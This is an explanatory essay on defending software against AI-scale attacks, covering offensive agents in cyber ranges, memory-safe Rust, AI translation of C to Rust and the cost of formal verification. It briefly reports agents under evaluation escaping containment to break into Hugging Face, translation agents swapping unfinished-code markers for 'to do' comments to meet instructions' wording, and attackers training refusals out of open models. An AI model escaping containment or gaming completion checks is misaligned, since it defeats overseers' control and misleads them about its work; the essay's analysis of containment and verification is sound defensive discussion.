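Zhuo and colleagues instead conclude from the same threats that defenders should train AI agents to hack. The need for skilled labour used to limit attackers to a few valuable targets, or to crude attacks on many. AI agents remove this limit by making attempts so cheap that most can fail. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000, for example, an attacker breaks even with one success in 500. Zhuo and colleagues don't expect AI companies' safeguards to prevent this, since attackers can run openly available models themselves and train the refusals out of them.

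They claim that only offensive agents can match the scale of AI attackers and predict what those attackers will do, because ordinary vulnerability detection finds flaws without showing which ones an attacker could exploit. That limitation is a good reason to test by attacking. Microsoft's MDASH already does something similar with the company's own code.

The word "only" is much harder to defend. Zhuo and colleagues illustrate the claim with a diagram but do not measure how offensive agents compare with other defences. They also want to release defensive agents that work "at machine speed", which would be pointless if those agents couldn't keep up. Some defences that are not agents, such as memory-safe code, also work against attacks at any scale.

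Their plan mostly supports better testing before release. The offensive agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems, and people would decide which versions of the agents could operate where. When an agent found a way in, developers would use the record of its attack to write patches and regression tests, which check that a repaired flaw has not returned. The agent would largely choose its own steps, but the people running the test would set its objective, and its permissions would end at the edge of the range. Such containment can fail, as it did in July 2026 when agents under evaluation escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

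Part of Zhuo and colleagues' plan concerns live defence. They would use the attack records to train separate agents for detection, diagnosis and repair, and release those agents. Some of them might respond to intrusions, but the case for offensive training doesn't settle how much they should do without a person.

Testing by AI also has a weakness, which Ghanem describes. If related models write and attack the software, they may overlook the same flaws. Suppose the model that writes the code leaves a certain kind of flaw in 10% of programs, and the tester misses 20% of such flaws when somebody else planted them. If the two fail independently, flaws escape in 2% of programs. But if the tester misses 60% of the related model's flaws, they escape in 6%. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the actual escape rate to the rate expected if failures were independent, which is three here. He hypothesises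 that builders, defenders and testers based on the same kind of model fail together, but nobody has yet measured all three. Testing with a differently trained model or a conventional analysis tool could reduce the overlap, as could a formal proof for the flaws it covers.

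## What memory-safe code removes and what it leaves

Advocates of prevention often start with memory-safe languages. How much these languages help depends on how reliably they prevent memory errors and how many intruders need such errors.

### How a memory error gives an attacker control

The error that let the group into Halden's upload server was a buffer overflow: the program wrote past the end of a buffer, the memory it had set aside for the file name. Dan Wallach, who runs a DARPA programme on replacing C code with Rust, uses a small login program as an example in his slides for the 2026 NDSS security conference (Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*). In outline, it works like this:

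```
password = room for 8 characters
success  = 0                      (stored just after password)
copy the visitor's input into password
if password is "s3cr8tpw", set success to 1
if success is not 0, let the visitor in
```

The C version copies however many characters the visitor types. If there are twelve, the last four overwrite `success`, which is then no longer 0, so the visitor gets in with the wrong password. In Halden's upload program, the neighbouring memory held the address of the instructions to run next, and the overlong file name overwrote that address.

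Bounds checks prevent a program from reading or writing outside a buffer. The program stores the length of each buffer and compares every position with it before reading or writing, so an attempt to write a ninth character to an eight-character buffer fails. Rust's compiler adds these checks automatically.

A use-after-free, the related error of using memory after its release, might look like this:

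```
upload = new memory, holding the address of save_file
release upload                    (the customer cancelled)
message = new memory              (the system reuses the same spot)
copy the customer's text into message
run the code whose address is in upload
```

The last line should run `save_file`, but the customer's text has replaced its address. A bounds check wouldn't detect this, because every write fits the space available. Java avoids the problem by keeping memory allocated as long as anything in the program refers to it, which takes extra work while the program runs.

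Rust's compiler does most of this work before the program runs, by enforcing rules about ownership. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, but only if the compiler can establish that no reference outlasts the value. Here, releasing `upload` ends its ownership, so the compiler rejects the last line and doesn't produce a program.

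Wallach expects that rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would eliminate both kinds of error, along with type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. The rewritten programs could still fail in other ways. *Safety, threadsafety*, part of a guide to Rust, explains that a safe program generally either does what the programmer wrote or crashes. Crashes can be expensive. Wallach traces a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to a Rust operation that stops the program when an expected value is missing. An attacker might therefore still be able to stop Halden's customers from uploading documents, but not to use the overflow to run code on the server.

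### Why Rust has an unsafe mode

The compiler cannot check some operations that programs need. Steve Klabnik, who has written widely about Rust, gives the example of a program that has to put data at a particular memory address and rely on a hardware device to collect it. Nothing in the source code shows whether that is safe. Programs also need to call older libraries written in C, and the compiler cannot check those calls either.

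For these cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`, which marks a block where a programmer can use raw memory addresses and call functions whose safety the compiler cannot check. O'Reilly's *Chapter 21. Unsafe Code* compares this to asking Rust to "just trust me". Most of the language's other checks still apply. Programmers normally put the block inside a function meant to be safe for the rest of the program to call, and they are responsible for ensuring that no call can corrupt memory. According to *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), errors in these wrappers have been a significant source of vulnerabilities in Rust software.

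### The 70% figure and the evidence from Android

The common estimate that about 70% of serious software flaws are memory errors comes from companies with a lot of C and C++ code. Curtail, a software company, cites Microsoft's statement that memory errors make up about 70% of the CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) it assigns each year. Wallach gives roughly the same share for critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, citing data that Microsoft's David Weston presented in 2023.

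The figure describes those products, not software in general. A similar estimate of 60–70% also depends on the mix of flaws in products written in unsafe languages, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk. A payroll website written in Java, for example, has few memory errors to remove.

The best-known evidence on switching to memory-safe languages comes from Google's Android operating system. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share for that year was below 20%. Google achieved this mainly by writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting the whole system.

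A falling share could simply mean that other flaws became more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024. If the counts and shares cover the same set of flaws, the total roughly halved, from about 293 to 150, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Android may have gained more code that could contain these other flaws, or researchers may have started looking harder for them.

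Vander Stoep also reports that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is closer to 1,000 per million. Google fixed the Rust flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library, before release. Android's memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to programs, would have prevented anyone from exploiting it anyway.

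One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

Unsafe Rust seems to be less prone to memory vulnerabilities than C and C++. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the rate seen in C and C++, those lines would have had around 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the actual number is so much lower, but suggests that the checks Rust still applies in unsafe blocks, the practice of wrapping unsafe code, and closer review all contribute.

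These data are observational, however, and Google did not choose at random which components to write in Rust. It was also improving its C and C++ code, which it says may have contributed to the decline. Researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, and the data include only vulnerabilities that someone has found. These differences make the exact ratio unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, especially since the compiler blocks the errors in question.

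Comparing raw CVE counts for Rust and C software is less informative because the counts can make Rust look worse than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, points out that the two communities treat potential memory flaws differently. Rust programmers generally consider a library faulty if any safe use of it could corrupt memory, even if no known application uses it that way. In C, the same problem often counts as a mistake by whoever called the library.

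Android's data show that developers can write a large system with far fewer memory flaws and with reasonable effort, since Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes. But this evidence also doesn't measure intrusions directly, so it doesn't show how many attacks on Android users failed as a result or what the attackers did next.

### Flaws inside safe languages

Every safe Rust program relies on a compiler and usually on a standard library, either of which can contain mistakes. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors in Rust's `core` and `std` libraries using Hyenas, a research version of the MDASH scanning system. Some of these errors allowed code written entirely in safe Rust to trigger undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what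 the program will do.

Bae's longer account, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), identifies three patterns of misplaced trust in unsafe code. The examples here are invented:

- **Trusting code not to panic.** A panic is Rust's orderly stop after an error, during which the program normally releases the memory it holds. Suppose a sorting function briefly keeps two copies of a value while it calls a comparison function that a programmer has supplied. If the comparison panics at that moment, the clean-up may release the same memory twice.
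- **Trusting user-provided implementations to be correct.** A programmer's list might report that it has ten items and then supply twelve. If the library has made room for ten and skips the bounds check, the last two land outside the buffer.
- **Trusting the underlying system.** The operating system might return a length that is larger than the buffer, and the library might use it without checking.

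Bae had earlier been on the Georgia Tech team that built Rudra, a tool for finding errors in unsafe Rust involving panics and faulty user-provided code. These errors still turned up in the standard library, so knowing about a pattern is not enough to eliminate it. Bae still considers such errors difficult, but thinks this kind of search can now find flaws at the boundary with the operating system. Despite the findings, Bae hasn't given up on Rust's safety model.

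The Rust compiler has had flaws as well. Anthropic's Claude found a five-line program in safe Rust that uses a compiler flaw more than seven years old to read memory after it has been freed (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). Another flaw, reported in October 2026, was 11 years old. The Rust project says that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*).

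Gaps in the compiler probably matter little to Halden's upload server, because its attackers choose the file names, not the source code. They matter more to a company that compiles strangers' programs and relies on Rust's rules to contain them. Flaws in the standard library are potentially more serious, because many programs share that code and some may pass an attacker's data to the faulty part. Sharing the code also helps defenders, who can search a limited amount of unsafe code thoroughly and fix a flaw once for everyone, although developers still have to rebuild their programs. The search is a good task for a bounded service.

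### The routes that remain

Many of the remaining flaws are ordinary mistakes about what a program should do. Kobzol's example is forgetting to check that only administrators can open the administrators' page. Halden's upload program might likewise let one customer read another's documents without any memory error. The confirmed flaws in an AI-assisted scan of Rust packages, published by Openwall (2026), included logic errors and flaws that let some inputs crash a program or make it extremely slow.

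A compiler can check memory safety because the rule is the same for every program, whereas rules about who may read which document differ from one program to the next. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic errors, eight of them in a Rust image library. The model's best method found 11 of the errors when it had to work out the intended rules itself, but it found all 21 by attempting informal proofs when the researchers supplied the rules. AI services can therefore remove many logic errors too, but they do much better if someone has written down what the program should do. Developers can also use proof tools to remove logic errors.

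Injection attacks exploit another kind of mistake, in which a program treats data as instructions. For example, an attacker might type a database command into the box for a customer's name, and a vulnerable program would run it. Wallach lists these attacks among the problems that safe languages don't fix, along with timing attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need and starting them early. Even when it discards the results, small differences in timing can reveal secret data. Because the cause is in the hardware, a correct Rust program can still leak that data.

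A compromised supplier can deliver malicious code in any language. According to the Russian-language news report *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026), the Rust security team learned on 20 August 2026 of malicious packages in the language's public registry. An attacker had released a new version of the widely used package `arrayref`. It brought in another package, whose build script downloaded malware. The attacker had probably taken over the maintainer's computer or login. Rust's memory rules did not prevent the attack, because the script worked as its author intended.

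Other intruders need no flaw in the code. They buy the dispatcher's password, phone her and pretend to be from the IT department, or find a storage folder that an employee has left open to the internet. Companies can be slow to correct such settings. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in outside suppliers' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly configured permissions.

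### How intrusions begin

Verizon and Google's security firm Mandiant both publish figures on how intruders first get in. Verizon's data, contributed by nearly a hundred organisations, cover more than 22,000 breaches, most of them from 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025. The shares for voice phishing and the less common routes come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and SecurityWeek.

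| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Pretexting (a false story that builds trust, often by phone) | 6% | no separate figure |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| An earlier compromise | no separate figure | 10% |

The categories don't match exactly, and both sets of shares cover only cases in which investigators could tell how the intruder got in. Changes from year to year can also mislead, since some of the fall in Verizon's figure for credential abuse reflects its decision to count pretexting separately, as Security Point Break (2026) notes. Still, exploits are the most common way in across two quite different samples, and begin slightly less than a third of intrusions in each. For cloud systems, however, voice phishing came first, at 23%, according to Google Cloud (2026).

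These figures describe only how intrusions start. Credential abuse began 13% of the breaches Verizon studied but played a part in 39%, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The Halden intrusion would count only towards the 39%, since the group entered through a memory error and then used the maintenance password. Suppliers or other third parties were involved in 48% of breaches. These categories overlap, so the shares cannot be added.

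Eliminating 70% of flaws would therefore not eliminate 70% of intrusions. The 70% is a share of flaws in certain products, including any that were never used in an attack. Charrier and colleagues attributed only about 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 to memory errors. If that share held for all exploited flaws, about 11% of Verizon's breaches would begin with memory errors (0.31 × 0.35). Even if the share were 70%, only 22% would.

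This calculation is rough because most exploited flaws are n-days, and their mix may be different. It may also understate the benefit, since an intruder who enters with a stolen password may later need a memory error to gain higher permissions. Both companies' data mostly predate the 2026 surge in AI-assisted bug finding, which could increase the share of intrusions that begin with exploits.

Memory-safe software would probably reduce the number of nights when Halden has an intruder on the network, but not give Halden any more time to respond when there is one.

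### What would show how far attackers switch routes

The estimates of 11% and 22% assume that an attacker who can no longer use a memory error gives up. Some will try a stolen password instead, and annual shares of breaches cannot show how many. If exploits fall from 31% of breaches to 20%, the other shares rise even if no attacker has changed methods. To count them, researchers would need the number of intrusions per company and how each intruder got in. For intrusions that exploited a flaw, researchers would also need the type of flaw and the programming language of the affected program.

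The best evidence would come from a staged change. Suppose a vendor moves 2,000 similar customers to a memory-safe version of its upload program, with 1,000 chosen at random to move a year before the rest. During that year, the group still using the old version has 20 intrusions through memory errors and 30 through other routes. The group using the new version has none through memory errors and 42 through other routes. The 12 extra intrusions suggest that attackers used other routes to replace 60% of the intrusions they lost, so the new version cut the total from 50 to 42 rather than to 30.

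Even this would miss attackers who moved on to companies outside the study. To find those attackers, investigators would have to follow known criminal groups from victim to victim. They would also have to record how much time and money the groups spent on each successful intrusion. If attackers switched routes but had to spend three times as much, the move to memory-safe code would still have helped defenders.

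## Whether AI can translate old code into safe languages

Google reduced Android's memory flaws mainly by writing new code in safe languages, but most organisations also depend on old C and C++. US Defense Department systems alone contain billions of lines of it, according to MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025). Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Hurley (2024) quotes him as saying that organisations can't afford to pay enough people to do it by hand. Programmers must work out what the old code does, often without help from whoever wrote it, and then reproduce that behaviour in a language with stricter rules.

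Wallach's first priority among this code is parsers, which turn incoming data into a form the program can use. He thinks hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++. Halden's vendor could therefore start with the part of the upload program that reads file names and documents.

### Why a literal translation gains little

Suppose the upload program sets aside 64 bytes for a file name and copies the name into them:

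```
char name[64];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The C function `strcpy` copies the whole name, however long it is. A literal translation into Rust looks roughly like this:

```
let mut name = [0 as c_char; 64];
unsafe { strcpy(name.as_mut_ptr(), input); }
```

This calls the same C function on the same 64 bytes, so a 200-character name overflows exactly as before. A Rust programmer would more likely write:

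```
let name = input.to_string();
```

Here `input` is a Rust string that carries its own length, and the copy gets as much memory as it needs.

C2Rust, a widely used rule-based translator, produces literal translations. Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) ran it on 24 C programs in *ORBIT*. Fifteen of the translations compiled, and on average 69.6% of their lines were unsafe. Android's low flaw rate for unsafe Rust probably doesn't apply to such code, because C2Rust copies the original's pointer arithmetic, including any mistakes.

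### How an AI translator works

Newer systems have a language model write the Rust, and use ordinary software to organise and check its work. They differ in detail, but most go through these steps:

1. The system analyses the C program. ORBIT, the translator that Farrukh and colleagues built, maps which functions call which, and starts with those that the others depend on.
2. It infers ownership and lifetimes, meaning which part of the program should release each piece of memory, and when. C code rarely states this, and a C pointer may not even show what kind of data it leads to. Intel's translator, which Arvinte and Cornelius describe in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026), searches for functions that use the data and shows them to the model.
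3. The model writes a Rust version of one function or data structure.
4. The compiler checks it. Intel's translator adds a line to every file that forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any that the model writes.
5. A test program runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares the results.
6. If the code doesn't compile or the results differ, the model tries again, usually with the error message to guide it.

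Translating an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) one function at a time is awkward because one feature may involve code in a dozen files. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI agents strip each C interpreter down first. The agents reduced mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, until it could do little more than print text. They translated that version, then restored the features in stages and tested the program after each one.

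### TRACTOR and the results so far

Wallach's DARPA programme, TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), began in June 2025 with six teams, one of which received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). It aims to translate C into Rust automatically, with the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*).

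MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, describe four measures, roughly in order of importance:

- For correctness, they run the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compare everything observable, including error messages. They keep some of the test programs hidden from the teams.
- For safety, they count the operations that need Rust's unsafe mode. People still have to interpret the count. One team's translator wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.
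- For performance, they measure speed and memory use.
- For style, reviewers score the code from 1 to 5 on matters such as ownership and error handling.

Programs that request memory while running are harder to express in safe Rust. The first set of test programs, Battery 01, leaves them out, but Battery 02 includes them. The largest project, at about 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git.

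Farrukh and colleagues report that the six teams passed an average of 82.2% of the tests on Battery 01, with a range of 48.0% to 98.7%. Schesch and Ernst (2026) found in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that C2Rust passed all 123 of the Battery 01 cases they tried, but a third to more than half of the lines in its literal translations were unsafe. The hard part is producing code that is both correct and safe. On Battery 02, Intel's translator, which forbids unsafe code in its core translation, produced versions that passed every test for 75 of 80 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4.

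AI translation has improved quickly. In early 2025, the best model solved 15% of the tasks in *CRUST-Bench*, a collection of 100 C projects, and 37% when it could see its errors and try again. A year later, a system called ORBIT passed every test on 22 of 24 projects from the same collection, most of them larger than average. The table compares ORBIT with three other recent systems.

| Work | C code translated | Tests passed | Unsafe code left |
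|---|---|---|---|
| Farrukh and colleagues | 24 programs of 213 to 3,621 lines | All tests for 22 of 24 programs | About 0.1% of lines |
| Schesch and Ernst | 338 TRACTOR cases of up to 6,611 lines | 325 of 338 cases | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines | 100% of supplied tests, 62–92% of unseen ones | None |
| Arvinte and Cornelius | A command-line program built on libgit2, 112,000 lines | Not equivalent at first; ran a benchmark script after repair | None |

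The rows aren't directly comparable. TRACTOR requires a translated library to work with existing C programs, which needs some unsafe code. Also, 128 of Schesch and Ernst's 338 cases are different configurations of one cryptographic program.

These translations cost far less than $1,000 a line, Wallach's rate for a manual rewrite. Wang and colleagues spent between $460 and $1,780 on each interpreter. Each translation ran for 28 to 90 hours and needed between 1 and 11 human interventions of about five minutes each. Intel's translation of 112,000 lines cost roughly $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions and other program elements. Rewriting the same code manually would cost $112 million at Wallach's rate.

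That comparison is too favourable to the AI, because Intel's first version compiled but crashed on basic commands, such as the one that shows who last changed each line of a file. The translator had left some file-handling functions empty, which the compiler accepts. A developer working with an AI model fixed these problems in eight hours, for another $6.50. Arvinte and Cornelius then confirmed that the benchmark script ran without crashing and that one command gave exactly the right output. Other commands may still contain errors, and finding them could cost much more than the translation did.

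To test the security benefit, Wang and colleagues also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it. The memory errors among these vulnerabilities disappeared. Most of their translated interpreters were slower than the originals, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) finds that none of three automated translators consistently matches human work on every measure of quality.

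These translations were research projects. The best-known rewrite in industry is still that of Android, where Google has replaced sensitive parts with Rust piece by piece over several years.

### Passing tests and preserving behaviour

A faithful translation behaves like the original on every input, but tests try only some inputs. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) compared the published output of eleven AI translators with the original C on newly generated inputs. All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of roughly 1,000 translations, most of them of small programs or single functions. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

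The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the checks had never compared the original and the translation on an input that would reveal the defect. For example, one function added a given number of characters to a piece of text. Its translation ignored the number, so a request for the first letter of "hello" added the whole word. None of the tests called that function. Another translation computed n² instead of n(2n − 1). The two formulas agree when n is 0 or 1, so a test using only those values would run every line of the function without revealing the error.

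Hassnain's tests also missed some bugs. They caught between 20% and 91% of those planted on purpose, depending on the translator, so the true number of defects is probably higher than the tests found.

Schesch and Ernst's system was one of the eleven. Hassnain found defects in 36 of its 149 testable translations, and 26 of the 36 had passed TRACTOR's hidden tests. In 14 of those 26, the C and Rust versions differed only in how they read numbers. For instance, the C version might accept " 12", with a leading space, while the Rust version rejected it. Most users would never notice, but the Rust version would be unusable for a customer whose old software always adds the space.

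AI can also help write better tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write comparison tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests reached 88% of the branches in the code on average, cost about $13 per library, and guided translation as well as tests by experts did. But as the n² example shows, tests can reach a piece of code without trying the values that matter.

A harder problem arises when the original code contains a mistake that people depend on. Suppose one of Halden's customers has sent 70-character file names for years. Each name overflows the 64 bytes, but the extra characters happen to land in memory that nothing else uses, so the uploads work. A safe version could make room for longer names, cut them off at 64 characters, or refuse them. Cutting them off or refusing them would break this customer's uploads, while making room for them might cause trouble in another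 program that expects short names.

Researchers handle such cases differently. Schesch and Ernst instruct their model to reproduce the C program's bugs exactly, and call true correctness "unknowable" because it depends on what the original programmers intended. Okhravi and colleagues also take the behaviour of the compiled C program as their standard, but exclude tests that involve known undefined behaviour from the automatic scoring. They aren't sure what a translator should do in these cases, but think the most dangerous choice is to change the behaviour without telling the developer.

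Trading memory errors for translation errors usually still improves security, because a wrong answer or a crash normally does less harm than a memory error. The exception is a mistake in code that checks passwords or permissions, which could let an intruder in. People make translation errors too. Schesch and Ernst report that researchers introduced errors into 13 of the 100 test suites when they adapted the C tests for CRUST-Bench by hand.

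### A bounded service with an imperfect check

Translation fits the definition of a bounded service well. The input is a fixed body of code, the job ends when the Rust version is ready, and the system never needs access to the machines that run the program or has to act within seconds. The model in Intel's translator has especially little freedom because ordinary software selects each piece of code, places the result and runs the compiler.

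Other systems let the model plan its own work, sometimes for days. They are still bounded, since people set the objective and the work stays in a separate copy of the code, but they need closer supervision. When Farrukh and colleagues asked an agent to translate one program in a single attempt, the result compiled and passed its tests, but only 64.4% of the functions were complete and the agent had translated only 3% of the original tests. Some agents also replaced a marker for unfinished code with a "to do" comment, which satisfied the wording of the instructions but left the code unfinished. ORBIT therefore verifies each step with conventional software instead of relying on the agent's own report. Wang and colleagues mention agents accidentally deleting important files as a reason for a person to step in, and the same risk is a reason to keep a copy of the original C code where the agent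 can't delete it.

The program's owner has to make most of the remaining decisions. One is what to do with the 70-character names, which can't be settled by testing. The owner also has to trust the new version enough to stop maintaining the old one. Wallach calls this "a high bar", because old programs often lack good tests and the code may be the only description of what they should do. Maintainers then have to learn Rust, and customers have to install the new version.

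Some systems can't yet be fully translated into safe languages. Code that controls hardware directly can't be entirely safe Rust, as Arvinte and Cornelius point out. These translators also start from source code, which is a more basic problem for Halden's fifteen-year-old dispatch system because the company that wrote it has closed. Even where translation is possible, Okhravi and other security researchers expect the full move to memory-safe systems to take decades, according to MIT.

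### Evidence from a translated system in use

To find out whether translation makes software safer in practice, developers would have to translate a large, widely used program such as libgit2, release the translation, and maintain both versions for a few years. Better benchmarks would not be enough. Researchers would search each version for flaws with the same tools and effort, since a new program can look safe because nobody has examined it yet. They would also record every failure users reported after switching.

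Suppose that after two years the C version has had 30 new security flaws, 20 of them memory errors, while the Rust version has had one memory error and 16 other flaws, such as logic errors. The translation has then removed 19 memory errors and added six other flaws, so most owners should switch if the flaws are about equally serious. If the Rust version has instead had 35 other flaws, most owners would do better to keep the C version and put a barrier around it.

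## How far formal verification can reach

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every input. Formal verification could therefore give the owner of a translated program much better grounds for switching to it. It can also rule out logic errors that memory-safe languages allow. But proofs have taken a great deal of work to write, and each is only as useful as the rule it proves.

### A valid proof of an incomplete rule

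Suppose Halden's vendor wants to prove that customers can't read each other's documents. The upload program decides who may read what with this check:

```
may_read(visitor, document):
    if visitor.company = document.owner, answer yes
    otherwise, answer no
```

The vendor specifies that the check may return yes only if the visitor's company owns the document. The proof has two cases. If the company owns the document, the program returns yes, which the rule allows. If it doesn't, the program returns no, and the rule still holds because it applies only to yes results. These cases cover every possible input, so a proof checker, which confirms that each step follows logically, accepts the proof.

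However, the program records the company of a visitor who hasn't logged in as "none". It also records "none" as the owner of a document that Halden's staff haven't yet assigned to a customer. The two match, so anyone on the internet can read that document. The proof is still valid, but the vendor forgot to require in the specification that the visitor be logged in. With that requirement, the proof would fail and reveal the flaw.

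Even a proof of the right rule relies on a trusted base, meaning everything that has to be correct for the proof to hold in practice. This usually includes the specification, the proof checker, the hardware, and a mathematical description of the programming language or processor. A proof about source code also relies on the compiler. The newsletter Computer Things notes that someone at the factory could add a backdoor to a chip whose design is correct. Every proof leaves some of the trusted base unproven, and a proof helps most when that base is much smaller or better tested than the program.

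### What engineers have proved

The best-known verified system is seL4, the kernel that Drexler cited. Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that it has 8,700 lines of C and that its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of code. These proofs show that the C code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that further proofs extend this result to the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler, and show that the kernel enforces access rights and controls the flow of information between programs.

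These results assume that the hardware works as described, and they don't cover timing leaks. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. The proofs also don't show that the programs running on top of the kernel are correct.

In its HACMS programme, DARPA tested how well such a kernel can protect a larger system. DARPA (2025) describes simulated attacks on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. Engineers had not verified all of the helicopter's software, but they used seL4 to isolate parts of it. The attackers had the source code but couldn't break out of the isolated parts. Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, so a company can benefit from a proof without employing people who can write one. The trials are encouraging, but a skilled team's failure in a limited exercise is weaker evidence than the proof itself. A helicopter also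 has far fewer functions than a company network.

Researchers have also verified a C compiler, CompCert, by proving that its output behaves like the program it compiles. If the original contains a memory error, the compiled version can contain it too. Firefox uses parts of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a verified authorization engine, which decides who may access what. According to Donaldson, its engineers found that proofs became more fragile as the code grew, enough to delay releases. With the kind of tool they used, renaming a variable can make a proof fail.

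Many important programs still have no such proof. For example, cloud services depend heavily on Raft, a method for keeping copies of data on several machines in agreement. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) says that none of the widely used Raft libraries has a published machine-checked proof of its code.

### The cost of 100,000 lines

The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, written after Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI-run spying campaign, estimates what it would cost to verify larger programs. It starts from seL4, which it counts as 10,000 lines of code and 20 person-years of work. Studies of seL4 and other large proofs suggest that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. In seL4, the specification grows roughly in line with the code. If effort also grows in line with the length of the proof, then:

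```
person-years = 20 × (lines of code ÷ 10,000)² ÷ speed-up from AI
```

Ten times as much code therefore takes a hundred times as much work. The essay's upper limit for a major project is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort that went into the Linux kernel. The formula gives these results:

| Speed-up from AI | Effort for 100,000 lines | Largest program within 7,500 person-years |
|---|---|---|
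| None | 2,000 person-years | about 190,000 lines |
| 10 times | 200 person-years | about 610,000 lines |
| 100 times | 20 person-years | about 1.9 million lines |

Even 200 person-years would occupy 40 people for five years. A hundredfold speed-up from AI would let people verify a program only ten times as long. Linux now has about 40 million lines of code.

This estimate is based on only one project and leaves out the work of writing specifications, as the essay acknowledges. Even the effort figure for seL4 depends on which work is counted. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) gives 11 person-years for the two main stages of the proof, and the developers thought they could do a similar job in 8. Starting from 8 would reduce the estimate for 100,000 lines from 2,000 person-years to 800.

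CompCert offers a rough check on the formula. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines of compiler in a development of 42,000. For 6,000 lines, the formula predicts about 7 person-years, close to the 6 that the essay lists. The essay's own count of 46,000 lines, for which the formula predicts over 400 person-years, seems to include the proof. A rule that effort grows in direct proportion to code would predict 12 person-years for the compiler, which isn't unreasonable either. Two projects by different teams, proving different things, are too little evidence to tell which rule is right.

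Engineers might also avoid much of the effort by proving modules separately. If they divide 100,000 lines into ten modules of 10,000, each module takes 20 person-years to verify, for a total of 200 instead of 2,000, without any help from AI. In general, splitting a program into *k* equal modules divides the effort by *k*.

That estimate is the best case, because each module's specification must also describe what the module requires from the others. If these additions double the length of every specification, each module takes four times as long and the total rises to 800 person-years, which is still less than half the original figure. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof were rarely small or stable. But a minimal kernel is unusually hard to divide, so estimates based on seL4 may overstate how steeply effort grows with specification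 length for programs with more independent parts.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

The essay gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years. For writing proofs, developments in 2026 already make that estimate look too low.

The strongest evidence comes from *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), in which AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The proofs depend on a trusted base that includes about 26,000 lines of specifications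 and processor description.

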